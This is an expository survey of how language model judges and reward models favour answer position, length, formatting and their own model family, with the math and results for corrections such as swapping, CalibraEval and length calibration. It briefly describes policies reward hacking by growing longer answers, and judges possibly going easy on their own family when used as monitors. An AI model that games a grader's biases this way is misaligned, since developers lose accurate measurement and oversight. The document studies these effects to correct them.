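# Hand-designed and learned corrections for biases in language model judges and reward models

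## How do language model judges work, and what is a correction?

A language model judge is a language model that grades other models' answers, following instructions in its prompt. Researchers turned to such judges because human grading is slow and expensive, and because older automatic metrics compare a text with a reference answer, which works poorly when a question has many good answers. A reward model is trained on people's preferences to give each answer a numerical score instead of a written verdict, and developers mostly use the scores to train other models. Both kinds of grader are also affected by things unrelated to quality, such as which answer comes first in the prompt. A correction is an adjustment meant to remove such an effect.

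### Judges

In pairwise judging, the prompt contains a question and two answers, A and B, and the judge has to pick the better one. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) allowed three verdicts (A, B or tie) and required the judge to give reasons with each. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, so a researcher can also read the probability the judge gave to "A". A judge that gives A a probability of 0.55 returns the same verdict as one that gives it 0.95. Some corrections change this probability and then derive the verdict from it.

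In single-answer judging, the judge sees one answer and grades it. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for judges that read images as well as text, the judge is prompted to give detailed feedback first and then a whole-number score from 1 to 10. Other prompts include a rubric, a list of criteria. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, has physician-written rubrics, and a judge checks each reply against one criterion at a time. The score is the points earned divided by the points available.

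Order effects remain even when a judge grades one answer at a time, because the prompt still lists the possible scores in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats this list as a multiple-choice question and reports that six judges on four datasets tended to favor options in particular positions.

### Reward models

Training a reward model starts from preference pairs: a prompt, the answer a person preferred and the answer the person rejected. Engineers take a language model and add an output layer that produces a single number, which they usually read at the last word of the answer. They then need a rule that connects two such numbers to a human choice. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If answer 1 has score $r_1$ and answer 2 has score $r_2$, then

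$$P(\text{answer 1 preferred}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With scores of 2 and 1 the difference is 1, and the formula gives answer 1 a 73% chance of being the preferred one.

The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose answer 1 and 1.31 if they chose answer 2, so wrong orderings produce a larger loss and larger updates to the model. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that only the difference between scores matters. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, so a reward of 2 is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

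Now suppose answer 2 is longer and the reward model adds 1.5 to its score for length. The scores become 2 and 2.5, and the chance that answer 1 wins drops from 73% to 38%, even though it is the better answer. A perfect correction would subtract 1.5, but nobody knows that number, and estimating it is most of the difficulty.

A reward model can easily learn such a bonus, because the loss rewards any feature that helps predict people's choices, whatever the reason for those choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that preference labels are not ground truth like the answers to mathematics problems, because people judge under time pressure and may reward a confident answer that is wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several of the formula's assumptions that often fail in practice, including that one number captures everything people prefer and that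 it makes no difference who did the labelling.

### Four biases

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, give a usable general definition. A judge is biased when its verdicts shift systematically with something irrelevant to the task while the quality of the answers stays fixed. Four cases come up again and again:

- Position bias is favouring an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Example: the judge sees the same answer twice and picks A.
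- Length bias, or verbosity bias, is favouring longer (sometimes shorter) answers beyond what their quality warrants. Example: three paragraphs beat three sentences that contain the same facts.
- Style bias is favouring formatting when the content is the same. Example: a version with headings and bullet points beats the identical text in plain prose.
- Self-preference is favouring answers from the judge's own model or model family beyond their quality. Example: a Gemini judge picks Gemini's answer over an equally good one from Claude.

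The size of a bias varies a lot by type and by judge. A preference for longer answers is a bias only if the extra length doesn't help the reader.

All four definitions need a baseline, the verdict an unbiased judge would give. Sometimes this is easy to establish. Soumik built pairs for which the right verdict is a tie, and measured bias as the share of verdicts for one side minus the share for the other, so 0 means no bias and 1 means the judge always picks, say, the longer answer. Self-preference is harder to measure, because two models rarely write equally good answers and a strong model may be right to prefer its own. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the rank outside judges give the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the outside judges did, and hiding the models' names made almost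 no difference.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, measured self-preference against a different baseline. They looked at questions where the judge's own answer was the worse of the two. A judge that could not solve the problem may be guessing, and would then pick its own bad answer about as often as another model's. So they replaced the judge's answer with a similarly bad one from another model, and counted as self-preference only how much more often the judge picked its own. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, guessing accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. Some bias remained, but a correction tuned to the older figures would have been much too large, even though the judges' verdicts on their own answers were the same under both measurements.

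### Why more verdicts do not fix a bias

Judges also make random errors, so a judge asked the same question twice may give different verdicts. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) models a judgment as the sum of true quality, a bias that stays with the judge, and noise that differs each time. If a judge adds half a point to every long answer and its scores also vary randomly by about a point, averaging a hundred of its scores for a long answer reduces the random variation to about a tenth of a point but leaves the half-point bias unchanged.

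Hiring different judges helps only as far as their biases differ. If $k$ judges have biases with variance $\sigma_\beta^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average bias is

$$\sigma_\beta^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right]$$

which never falls below $\rho\,\sigma_\beta^2$, however many judges join. Any bias common to all judges comes on top, and averaging does not touch it. Arbuzov's example is a panel of twelve with a correlation of 0.9. Their random noise falls to 0.29 of one judge's, while for removing bias the twelve are worth about 1.1 independent judges. The average looks far more precise and is nearly as wrong.

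In experiments, adding votes raised accuracy only slightly. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested a single small judge on questions with many superficially attractive wrong answers. Its accuracy was 0.463 with one vote, 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges from seven model families gave only as much information as 2.18 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best single member on 71.8%. Treating such votes as independent also makes significant results more frequent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) resampled panels of 100 answer pairs. A significance test that counted every vote separately found a significant result in 79% of panels, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once.

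Averaging does not remove this shared error, whether it comes from bias in the sense above or from a lack of knowledge. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 lacks knowledge, and Zhou and colleagues class that as a judgment error. No irrelevant feature caused the mistake, so a length or style correction cannot fix it. Kohli's main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. That task has no rival answers that could differ in length or formatting, so much of the shared error there is presumably ignorance.

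Judging two answers again in swapped order differs from ordinary averaging because the second run reverses the position bias, so the two biases cancel. Length bias remains because the same answer is longer in both runs. This bias can be strong. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' ratings of how verbose a text was correlated with its raw length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human ratings of the same samples.

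### Where a bias does its damage

Leaderboards are the most visible use of model judges, and a biased judge moves models up or down a list that buyers and developers read. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester of AI models, announced a rotating panel of model judges for the most heavily weighted test in its index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now describes panels of three judges from different companies for another test, with one of the three drawn for each verdict, to reduce bias towards a judge's own model family. This should dilute self-preference, because the other two judges do not share it, but it would not reduce a bias towards long answers that all three have. Gemini 4 Argon is the only judge for a separate ranking of short videos, and it is also one of the models in that ranking.

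The effects of a biased reward model build up during training, because the policy (the model being trained) produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Length bias in a leaderboard misorders existing answers, whereas in a reward model it causes the policy to write longer answers, whether or not they are better. Zhou and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, in which the policy gains reward through a pattern irrelevant to the task.

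Developers also use judges to monitor a model's outputs for problems. Roytburg and colleagues say self-preference could bias uses such as monitoring and guardrails. A monitor might judge outputs from its own model family more leniently, for example, though their experiments test choices between answers, not monitoring.

### Four choices in every correction

HealthBench scores tend to rise with length, and the standard adjustment fits on one line. As *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model, writes it,

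$$s_{\text{len}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000)$$

where $s$ is the original score between 0 and 1, $\ell$ the length of the answer in characters and $c$ a constant. Somebody had to decide four things to get this formula: which feature to correct (characters), what mathematical form the correction takes (a straight line), how large it is ($c$), and what an unbiased result would be (the score the answer would have earned at 2,000 characters). On HealthBench Professional, a version built on clinicians' conversations, $c$ is 0.0000294. KMed-31B's answers there average about 4,400 characters and lose about 7 points out of 100. GPT-5.6-sol's average about 3,100 and lose about 3.

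Each choice is open to dispute. The straight-line correction, for example, gives a bonus to every answer under 2,000 characters. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system, reports that the system's answers below that length had the worst rubric scores, averaging 0.47 against 0.68 for those between 2,000 and 3,000 characters. The size of the deduction also varies, from 2.9 points per thousand characters on HealthBench Professional to 6.0 on the original HealthBench and 7.8 on its hard subset. The 2,000-character figure hardly matters for a ranking, since changing it moves every score by the same amount. The assumption that longer answers don't deserve their extra credit matters more. People also respond to corrections, as MDIA's developers did when they wrote a length target into their system's prompt with the deduction in mind, and the average answer shrank from 4,383 characters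 to 2,789.

What separates the three kinds of correction is who or what settles each choice.

| Kind of correction | Feature | Form | Size | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed | Designer | Designer | Designer | Designer |
| Label-free | Designer | Designer, sometimes the data | The judge's own outputs | Designer |
| Human-calibrated | Designer, sometimes with help from the data | Designer or the data | The calibration set | People's judgments |

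Soumik's swap rule is entirely hand-designed and uses no data. The judge evaluates both orders, and if the two verdicts disagree, the result is a tie. The HealthBench formula is also hand-designed for anyone who applies it with the published constant, however that constant was first calculated.

A label-free correction measures the size of a bias from the judge's own outputs. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) had two models answer with instructions to be concise, instructions to be detailed, or no instruction about length, and recorded how the automatic grader's scores changed. Scores rose by 0.058 per thousand characters, and the researchers used that slope to adjust the scores of all ten models in the benchmark. This left one ranking unchanged and changed which model came second in the other. But a model told to be detailed adds content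 as well as words, and the researchers say that their slope mixes the two. Label-free fitting in general has this limit, because the judge's outputs can show how much its scores change with length but not how much they should.

Human-calibrated corrections use a calibration set, which is a sample of cases that people have also judged. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) defines bias as the gap between the judge's confidence and the rate at which people prefer an answer, within a group of similar cases. For example, one group might be all the pairs in which the first answer is longer and the judge is about 80% confident in it. If people prefer that answer only 65% of the time, the judge is 15 points too confident, and the correction lowers its confidence by about that much. If people prefer it 80% of the time, the correction doesn't change the judge's confidence, even though the judge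 favours long answers. The method can also account for groups that nobody named, provided its numerical summary of the answers contains enough information about the judge's errors, but the guarantee is stronger for named groups.

The designer of a learned correction lets human labels set the target, but still chooses the features or the numerical summary, the questions in the calibration set and the people who label them. Those people will not all agree. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that pooling many people's comparisons to train a reward model does not recover a neutral human preference, because the resulting score depends on how the designers sampled the comparisons and which model they fitted to them. Similarly, a judge calibrated on clinicians' choices and one calibrated on patients' choices may rank the same pair of answers differently, even if neither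 shows any bias on its own calibration set.

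## What do swapping the answers and rewording the prompt fix?

Position bias is the easiest of the four biases to correct without human labels, because nobody disputes that the order of the answers shouldn't affect the verdict. If a judge picks slot A in both orders, it is wrong at least once, whichever answer is better. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tests judges of news summaries on this basis alone.

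### Two versions of swapping

The judge reads the question with answer 1 in slot A and answer 2 in slot B, then reads it again with the answers exchanged. A program translates the second verdict back, so an "A" in the second run counts for answer 2. The designer can then apply the tie rule, already described, which turns disagreements into ties, or average the two runs. Averaging picks answer 1 if its mean probability across the two runs is above 0.5. Both methods double the number of judge calls, and averaging also needs the judge's probabilities, which not every provider exposes.

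A small model makes the difference between the two versions clear. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, a method that also draws on some human labels, describe a judge's choice between two answers as

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = s + ab$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the judge picks answer 1, and $\operatorname{logit}(p)$ is its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The term $s$ is the judge's preference for answer 1 apart from any order effect, and $b$ is its preference for whichever answer comes first. The variable $a$ is 1 when answer 1 comes first and −1 when it comes second. Without the last term, this is the Bradley-Terry formula, with $s$ as the difference between the two answers' scores.

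Suppose $s = 0.4$ and $b = 1$, so the judge slightly prefers answer 1 and strongly prefers whatever it reads first.

| | Log-odds | Probability of answer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 comes first | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| Answer 1 comes second | −0.6 | 0.35 |
| Mean of the two probabilities | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Order term removed | 0.4 | 0.60 |

The last two rows differ because the logistic curve flattens towards 0 and 1. The order effect adds 0.20 to the probability in one run and subtracts 0.24 in the other, so the two changes don't quite cancel. They cancel exactly in log-odds, where the mean of 1.4 and −0.6 is 0.4.

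In this example the gap is tiny, but it grows with the bias. With $b = 3$ the mean probability falls to 0.52, although the judge's preference for answer 1 is unchanged. Cai and colleagues prove that the mean is always closer to 0.5 than the corrected probability and always on the same side of 0.5, so either can be used to count wins. But anyone who uses the mean as a probability, for example to send uncertain cases to a person, will find that a judge with a strong position bias appears uncertain about every case.

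The tie rule loses more information. In the example, the judge picks answer 1 in one run and answer 2 in the other, so the rule records a tie and discards the judge's mild preference. Under this model, the two verdicts disagree whenever $|b| > |s|$. With $b = 1$, every pair on which the judge's corrected confidence is below 73% becomes a tie. With $b = 0.1$, the limit is about 52%. The number of ties therefore depends on both how biased the judge is and how close the answers are.

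In this model, $s$ includes length bias and any other error that swapping doesn't remove. The 0.4 in the example might be −0.1 for quality plus 0.5 for length. Swapping would then give a consistent verdict for the worse answer.

Collecting more comparisons doesn't separate a judge's bonus for length from the quality of long answers either. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that if long answers are assumed to be somewhat better and the judge's length bonus smaller by the same amount, every predicted probability stays the same. On 48 sets of real verdicts, all the bonuses they assumed fitted equally well, and 26 times as many comparisons didn't change this. The order effect doesn't have this problem because the same answer appears in both positions. To separate the length bonus from quality, a researcher has to show the judge the same content at two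 lengths. When Xu and colleagues did this, the data could distinguish the two.

Swapping every pair is sometimes unnecessary. If $b$ is roughly constant for a judge, a researcher can estimate it from a few swapped pairs and subtract it everywhere else. When Cai and colleagues kept only 5% of the swapped copies in three benchmarks, their fits with an order term stayed stable, while a fit that ignored order got much worse. When they simulated judges whose order effect varied from pair to pair, the typical error in the estimated $b$ rose from 0.039 to 0.114, still far below the 0.68 that comes from assuming no order effect.

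### How much does the order matter?

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Judging the Judges*, collected over 150,000 judgments from 15 judges on 22 tasks, with answers from about 40 models. They measured whether a judge repeats its verdict on an identical prompt, whether it picks the same answer after a swap, and whether its choices favour one position. Position bias exceeded the chance variation seen in the repeat runs, and it varied a lot between judges and tasks. It depended strongly on the quality gap between the answers and was larger when the gap was small. The length of the prompt's parts had little influence.

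The order-effect model predicts this pattern even for a judge whose $b$ never changes. With $b = 1$ and $s = 3$, the two orders give answer 1 probabilities of 0.98 and 0.88, so the verdict is the same in both. A flip rate therefore depends on both the judge and the difficulty of the pairs, which helps explain why recent measurements differ so much.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports the lowest figures. They swapped the order of the answers in 439 pairs, counted how often each judge's verdict changed, and subtracted the changes that also occur when a judge sees the same prompt twice. After this subtraction, swapping changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with 21 for GPT-4o and 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

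Zarei and colleagues gave judges a much harder choice. Four models summarised 200 science articles from the Guardian at nearly equal length, and four judges had to pick a winner from each pair, with no ties allowed. Swapping the order of the summaries changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. These judges, which include GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, are older than the five above, so the closeness of the pairs is probably only part of the explanation. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), where eight judges compared answers containing advertisements, the average error after a swap was 31%, and the best judge's was 24%.

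The direction of the bias is no more stable than its size. In Zarei and colleagues' study, judges tended to favour the summary printed next to the article. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first slot in both runs for 52% of pairs and the second slot for 1%. When the article came last, the figures were 7% and 26%. A designer who estimates $b$ with one prompt template and then changes the template may correct in the wrong direction. Judges also differ from one another under the same template. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which also uses summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the same slot in both orders 795 times, and 794 of those were the second slot. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no order effect on the same data.

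Some published figures for position bias look small because they measure a judge's overall preference for one slot, not how often its verdict changes when the answers are swapped. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports how far each judge's share of "A" verdicts is from one half. Across 21 judges, this ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, with lower values for reasoning and frontier models. Flips towards A and flips towards B cancel out in this measure. Soumik found a position bias of at most 0.04 in five judges when both slots held identical answers. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of ties rose from 3% to 14% under the tie rule, so it contradicted itself on roughly a tenth of real pairs even though it favoured neither slot.

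Position bias can also return when a language model is trained further. Typed decision models, most of which are language models with extra training, are judges that take little compute and return a probability for each option without writing any text. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of them and found that swapping the answers changed up to 24% of a model's verdicts, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore the order. Two of the eight were built on Qwen3.8-27B, which is one of the five nearly unbiased judges. Averaging the probabilities from both orders removed the bias by construction and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

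### Learning the correction from swapped verdicts

Swapping means running the judge twice on every comparison for as long as it is in use. *CalibraEval* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses swapped runs once, to learn a function that turns the judge's raw probability for "A" into a corrected one. This correction is label-free in the sense used earlier.

For each pair in the sample, the judge runs three times. The first run lists answer 1 as A and then answer 2 as B. The next keeps those labels but prints the B line first, and the last exchanges the answers, so that answer 2 is now A. Call the three probabilities of "A" $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$. A judge that ignored order and labels would have $p_0 = p_1$ and $p_0 + p_2 = 1$. Li and colleagues look for the function $g$ that comes closest to this, by minimising the sum over all pairs of

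$$[g(p_0)+g(p_2)-1]^2 + [g(p_0)-g(p_1)]^2 - \lambda\,[g(p_0)-g(p_2)]^2$$

The last term, with $\lambda = 0.5$ in the experiments, rewards $g$ for telling the answers apart. It is needed because a function that returned 0.5 for everything would satisfy the other two terms perfectly.

The function must also never give a higher raw probability a lower corrected one. To guarantee this, the algorithm sorts all observed probabilities and assigns each a positive step. $g$ at each point is the sum of the steps up to that point, divided by the sum of all the steps. Gradient descent adjusts the steps, and a final fit joins the points with rising or level line segments so that $g$ also works for new probabilities.

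In the worked example, the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.80 when A is answer 1 and 0.65 when A is answer 2. These add up to 1.45, but they should add up to 1. A function that maps 0.80 to 0.60 and 0.65 to 0.40 fixes this, and subtracting $b = 1$ from the log-odds gives those values. So CalibraEval could find the same curve as the order-effect correction, without the designer having to assume its shape.

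Li and colleagues tried the method on six judges and three benchmarks. They measured agreement between the verdicts from different arrangements on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Average agreement rose from 31.1 to 39.2 for Llama-3-8B and from 40.7 to 45.8 for GPT-3.5, but only from 78.1 to 78.5 for GPT-4o, which was already more consistent and had less to gain. Accuracy for three of the weaker judges rose by 0.3 to 3.6 points.

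CalibraEval would not correct a judge that always picks the longer answer with full confidence, because that judge already satisfies both conditions in the objective. Also, $g$ takes only the probability as input, so if the order effect is strong on summaries and weak on mathematics, one curve fitted to both will be wrong for each.

PORTIA, an earlier method also known as split and merge, cuts both answers into pieces, lines up pieces with similar content and puts them into one prompt, so that neither answer comes entirely first. Li and colleagues object that methods of this kind usually take several rounds of interaction, which makes them expensive, and that their effect on position and label bias remains uncertain.

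### Nine strategies on five judges

Soumik's study is useful because it compares swapping with changes to the prompt on the same judges and the same pairs. The experiments ran from April to June 2025 and covered nine strategies, including a plain baseline prompt. Four others matter most here:

- Swapping, with the tie rule.
- A rubric with five criteria, which the judge scores from 1 to 5 before it gives a verdict.
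- Step-by-step reasoning before the verdict.
- A combined strategy, which puts the rubric and the reasoning into one prompt and runs it in both orders.

The rest were two kinds of voting panel, a prompt with a reference answer and a larger combination.

To measure the biases one at a time, Soumik made 375 controlled pairs. The length pairs matched an answer of about 64 words with an expanded version of about 178 words that added detail but no new facts. The style pairs matched markdown with plain prose of the same content, in both orders. Other pairs had identical answers or answers from different models. In 25 pairs, the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, so the longer one was better. Each of the five judges chose the complete answer in these pairs at least 88% of the time.

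The table below gives the bias scores for the other length and style pairs. Positive scores indicate a bias towards markdown or the longer answer.

| Judge | Style, baseline | Length, baseline | Length, step by step | Length, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
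| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

Against these numbers, a position bias of 0.04 is close to nothing. The correction that everybody uses addresses the smallest bias in the study.

Human readers may also prefer markdown. Soumik and a volunteer tested this by judging 30 of the style pairs. They preferred the markdown version 57% of the time and agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs, about what chance would give. Four judges chose markdown in 73% to 97% of the same pairs, and GPT-4o did in 53%. The sample is very small, so the human figure has a margin of error of about 13 points. The two Gemini models are well outside that margin, but Llama's 73% is barely outside it. The preference also depends on the subject. Claude always chose markdown for mathematics but had no preference in creative writing.

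The next table gives the percent agreement with human labels. The first number in each cell is for 400 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of everyday chatbot questions. The second is for 200 pairs from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other has some superficial appeal.

| Judge | Baseline | Swap | Rubric | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 / 83.5 | 66.7 / 76.0 | 66.0 / 84.0 | 66.2 / 83.5 | 65.5 / 76.5 |
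| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 / 80.0 | 68.2 / 78.5 | 65.5 / 82.0 | 65.5 / 83.0 | 71.0 / 81.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 / 74.0 | 58.8 / 70.0 | 60.0 / 74.0 | 65.2 / 87.0 | 69.5 / 78.0 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 / 66.5 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 67.2 / 58.5 | 66.0 / 70.5 | 69.5 / 53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 / 73.4 | 66.5 / 62.3 | 64.0 / 71.9 | 65.4 / 76.4 | 65.7 / 65.3 |

On MT-Bench, five of the twenty differences from the baseline are statistically significant: the combined strategy for Claude, Flash and Llama, reasoning for Claude, and swapping for Flash. Some of twenty tests will come out significant by chance, and a standard correction for this leaves three: the combined strategy for Claude and Flash, and reasoning for Claude. A simpler test, which counts the pairs that each strategy newly gets right or wrong, leaves only the combined strategy for those two judges. With 400 pairs, the study could detect differences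 of about 4 to 5 points, so it can't establish whether the small gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o are real. The rubric alone produced no significant gain anywhere.

Swapping raised agreement on MT-Bench for every judge, even though there seemed to be hardly any position bias to remove. Ties probably explain the gain. People called 24% of these pairs ties, whereas four of the five judges did so for only 3% or 4% at baseline. The tie rule can only keep a verdict or turn it into a tie, so when Flash newly got 31 pairs right and 12 wrong after swapping, nearly all of the 31 must have been pairs that people had called ties. A judge contradicting itself after the swap was a rough sign that the two answers were close.

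LLMBar has no close calls to detect, and swapping lowered agreement there by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Three of the five drops remain significant after correction for multiple tests. A designer who knows that one answer is clearly better should average instead, or not swap at all. Soumik didn't test averaging, but it turns few verdicts into ties and so avoids this loss.

Reasoning did better on both sets. It never lowered agreement, and on LLMBar it raised Claude's by 13 points. It also reduced style bias, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it increased the bias towards longer answers in four of the five judges, most in GPT-4o, which had been almost neutral. The combined strategy gave Claude its best MT-Bench result but raised its style bias slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. A prompt can make a judge agree with people more often while making one of its biases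 worse, so anyone who changes a prompt to reduce a bias needs to measure that bias directly.

All five judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones treat length differently. Xu and colleagues tested fifteen judges, up to Claude Opus 4.8, and found that the cheap ones preferred elaborate answers but the frontier models did not. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers with extra words, all five of their 2026 judges switched to the other answer often enough to count as biased, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded padding. A fixed penalty for length would make a judge that already penalizes padding worse.

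### Asking the judge to be fair

The simplest approach is to tell the judge not to be biased. Li and colleagues added an instruction to ignore order, length and option labels and to be as objective as possible. On average across three benchmarks, five of their six judges became less consistent, including GPT-4o. Qwen-14B's agreement score fell from 28.7 to 15.9.

A more promising change is to let the judge declare a tie. Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option because they suspect that judges fall back on position when they find no difference in quality but have to pick a winner. On its own, the option often increased disagreement between the two orders. When judges compared overall quality, disagreement rose in six of eight combinations of judge and layout, mostly because judges chose "Equal" in one order and a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never used the option, but its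 disagreement still rose from 53% to 70% in the layout that put the article first.

The "Equal" option worked better when combined with written analysis, where the judge considers one criterion at a time, such as coherence or informativeness, and writes an assessment of both summaries before comparing them. With GPT-4o-mini and the summaries printed first, the two orders disagreed in 82% of comparisons without either change. Disagreement fell to 61% with "Equal" alone, 63% with analysis alone, and 36% with both. Across all eight combinations, using both changes cut disagreement by 44% to 65%.

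Much of that consistency comes from judges declining to pick a winner. With both changes in place, judges answered "Equal" in both orders in 51% to 67% of comparisons and named the same winner twice in only 9% to 29%. "Equal" is the right answer if the summaries really were equally good, but if people would have seen a difference, the judge has made an error that comparing the two orders no longer reveals. Only human labels can show which of these happened.

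## Is a fitted length correction better than a fixed penalty?

Swapping doesn't reveal length bias, so a length correction needs another way to decide how much of a long answer's score comes from its length. The simplest, as in the HealthBench formula, is to charge a fixed price per character:

$$r_{\text{pen}} = r - \alpha\,\ell$$

A fixed penalty changes the reward model's score $r$ to $r - \alpha\ell$, where $\ell$ is the length of the answer and $\alpha$ is the penalty per unit of length, which the designer picks. A fitted correction estimates this rate from the scores and lets it vary with length.

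The penalty comes from early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a policy against a reward model. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found in three settings that reward improved largely because answers got longer. Training with a reward that measured only length reproduced most of the benefits. Because length explained so much of the improvement, subtracting a length penalty from the reward is an obvious correction to try.

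### One price for every reward model

A common value of $\alpha$ is 0.001, which lowers an answer's score by 1.0 for every 1,000 extra characters. Suppose one answer is 1,000 characters longer than another and scores 0.6 higher. After the penalty it scores 0.4 lower, and its Bradley-Terry probability of being preferred falls from 65% to 40%. If a reward model with a larger scale scores the same answer 12 points higher, the penalty reduces the lead to 11 and barely changes the probability. The second model would need an $\alpha$ 20 times as large for the same effect.

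Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, applied a fixed length penalty with $\alpha = 0.001$ to many reward models. The penalty had no effect on Eurus-RM-7b. It also had no effect on most models that use the log-probability of the whole answer as the score, because those scores are large.

The penalty's effect also depends on how much the answers differ in length. On RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, the answers in 60% of pairs differ by less than 600 characters, so the penalty shifts the gap between their scores by less than 0.6. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions with answers from many language models, fewer than 40% of pairs are that close in length, so the same $\alpha$ is a stronger correction.

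A fixed penalty can even worsen the bias if a reward model already favours short answers, as it would for the newer judges that score padded answers lower. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on pairs of right and wrong answers to maths questions. The right answer was either short (171 words on average) or padded (477). An older model picked the right answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models did so less often, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected.

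### Subtracting the average score at each length

Post-hoc reward calibration, the method that Huang and colleagues proposed, replaces the fixed price with a curve. It is label-free and needs only a batch of answers that the reward model has already scored. It starts from the assumption that each score is the sum of two parts,

$$r(x) = r^*(x) + b(\ell(x))$$

where $r^*$ is the score the answer deserves and $b$ is a bonus that depends only on length. The rest is a matter of estimating $b$:

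1. Record the length and the score of every answer in the batch.
2. For each answer, find the answers closest to it in length. With large batches, Huang and colleagues used the nearest third.
3. Fit a straight line of score against length to these neighbours, giving more weight to the closer ones. An answer halfway to the edge of the neighbourhood counts for 0.67 of one at the centre.
4. Read off the line's value at the answer's own length. This is the average score the reward model gives to answers that long.
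5. Repeat the fit three times, with less weight on answers whose scores are far from the curve, so that a few strange scores don't bend it.
6. Subtract the curve from every score.

Suppose answer 1 has 2,000 characters and a score of 3.0, and answer 2 has 1,000 characters and a score of 2.4. The fitted curve is at 2.6 for 2,000 characters and 1.8 for 1,000, so the longer answer would typically score 0.8 higher. Answer 1 scores only 0.6 higher. Subtracting the curve's value from each score leaves 0.4 for answer 1 and 0.6 for answer 2, so answer 2 wins.

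This solves the problem of scale, because a reward model with scores 20 times as large has a curve 20 times as steep. If a model's scores fall with length, the curve slopes down and subtracting it helps long answers. Processing 300,000 scores takes only 30 seconds on one processor, and a few hundred scores are enough for a useful curve. Instead of fitting lines, a simpler version averages the scores of all answers within a fixed distance in length. It works almost as well on ordinary reward models, but it reduced the RewardBench score of one of the log-probability models from 71.5 to 49.9.

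### When long answers deserve their scores

The subtraction is right only if the curve contains nothing except bias. Huang and colleagues state this as an assumption about pairs of answers:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r^*(x_1) - r^*(x_2)\;\middle|\;\ell_1, \ell_2\right] = 0$$

Fitted length corrections assume that answers of any two lengths are equally good on average. They also assume that the length bias $b$ changes slowly with length and that the batch contains enough answers of every length, but these two conditions are much easier to meet.

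Now suppose that answers of 2,000 characters really are better than answers of 1,000 characters, by 0.5 on average, and that the reward model adds a bonus of only 0.3. The curve still rises by 0.8. Answer 1's lead of 0.6 then consists of 0.3 from the length bonus and 0.3 from quality, so it should win, but the method subtracts 0.8 and makes it lose. The scores would be the same if the whole 0.8 were bias. Xu and colleagues found the same ambiguity in judges' verdicts.

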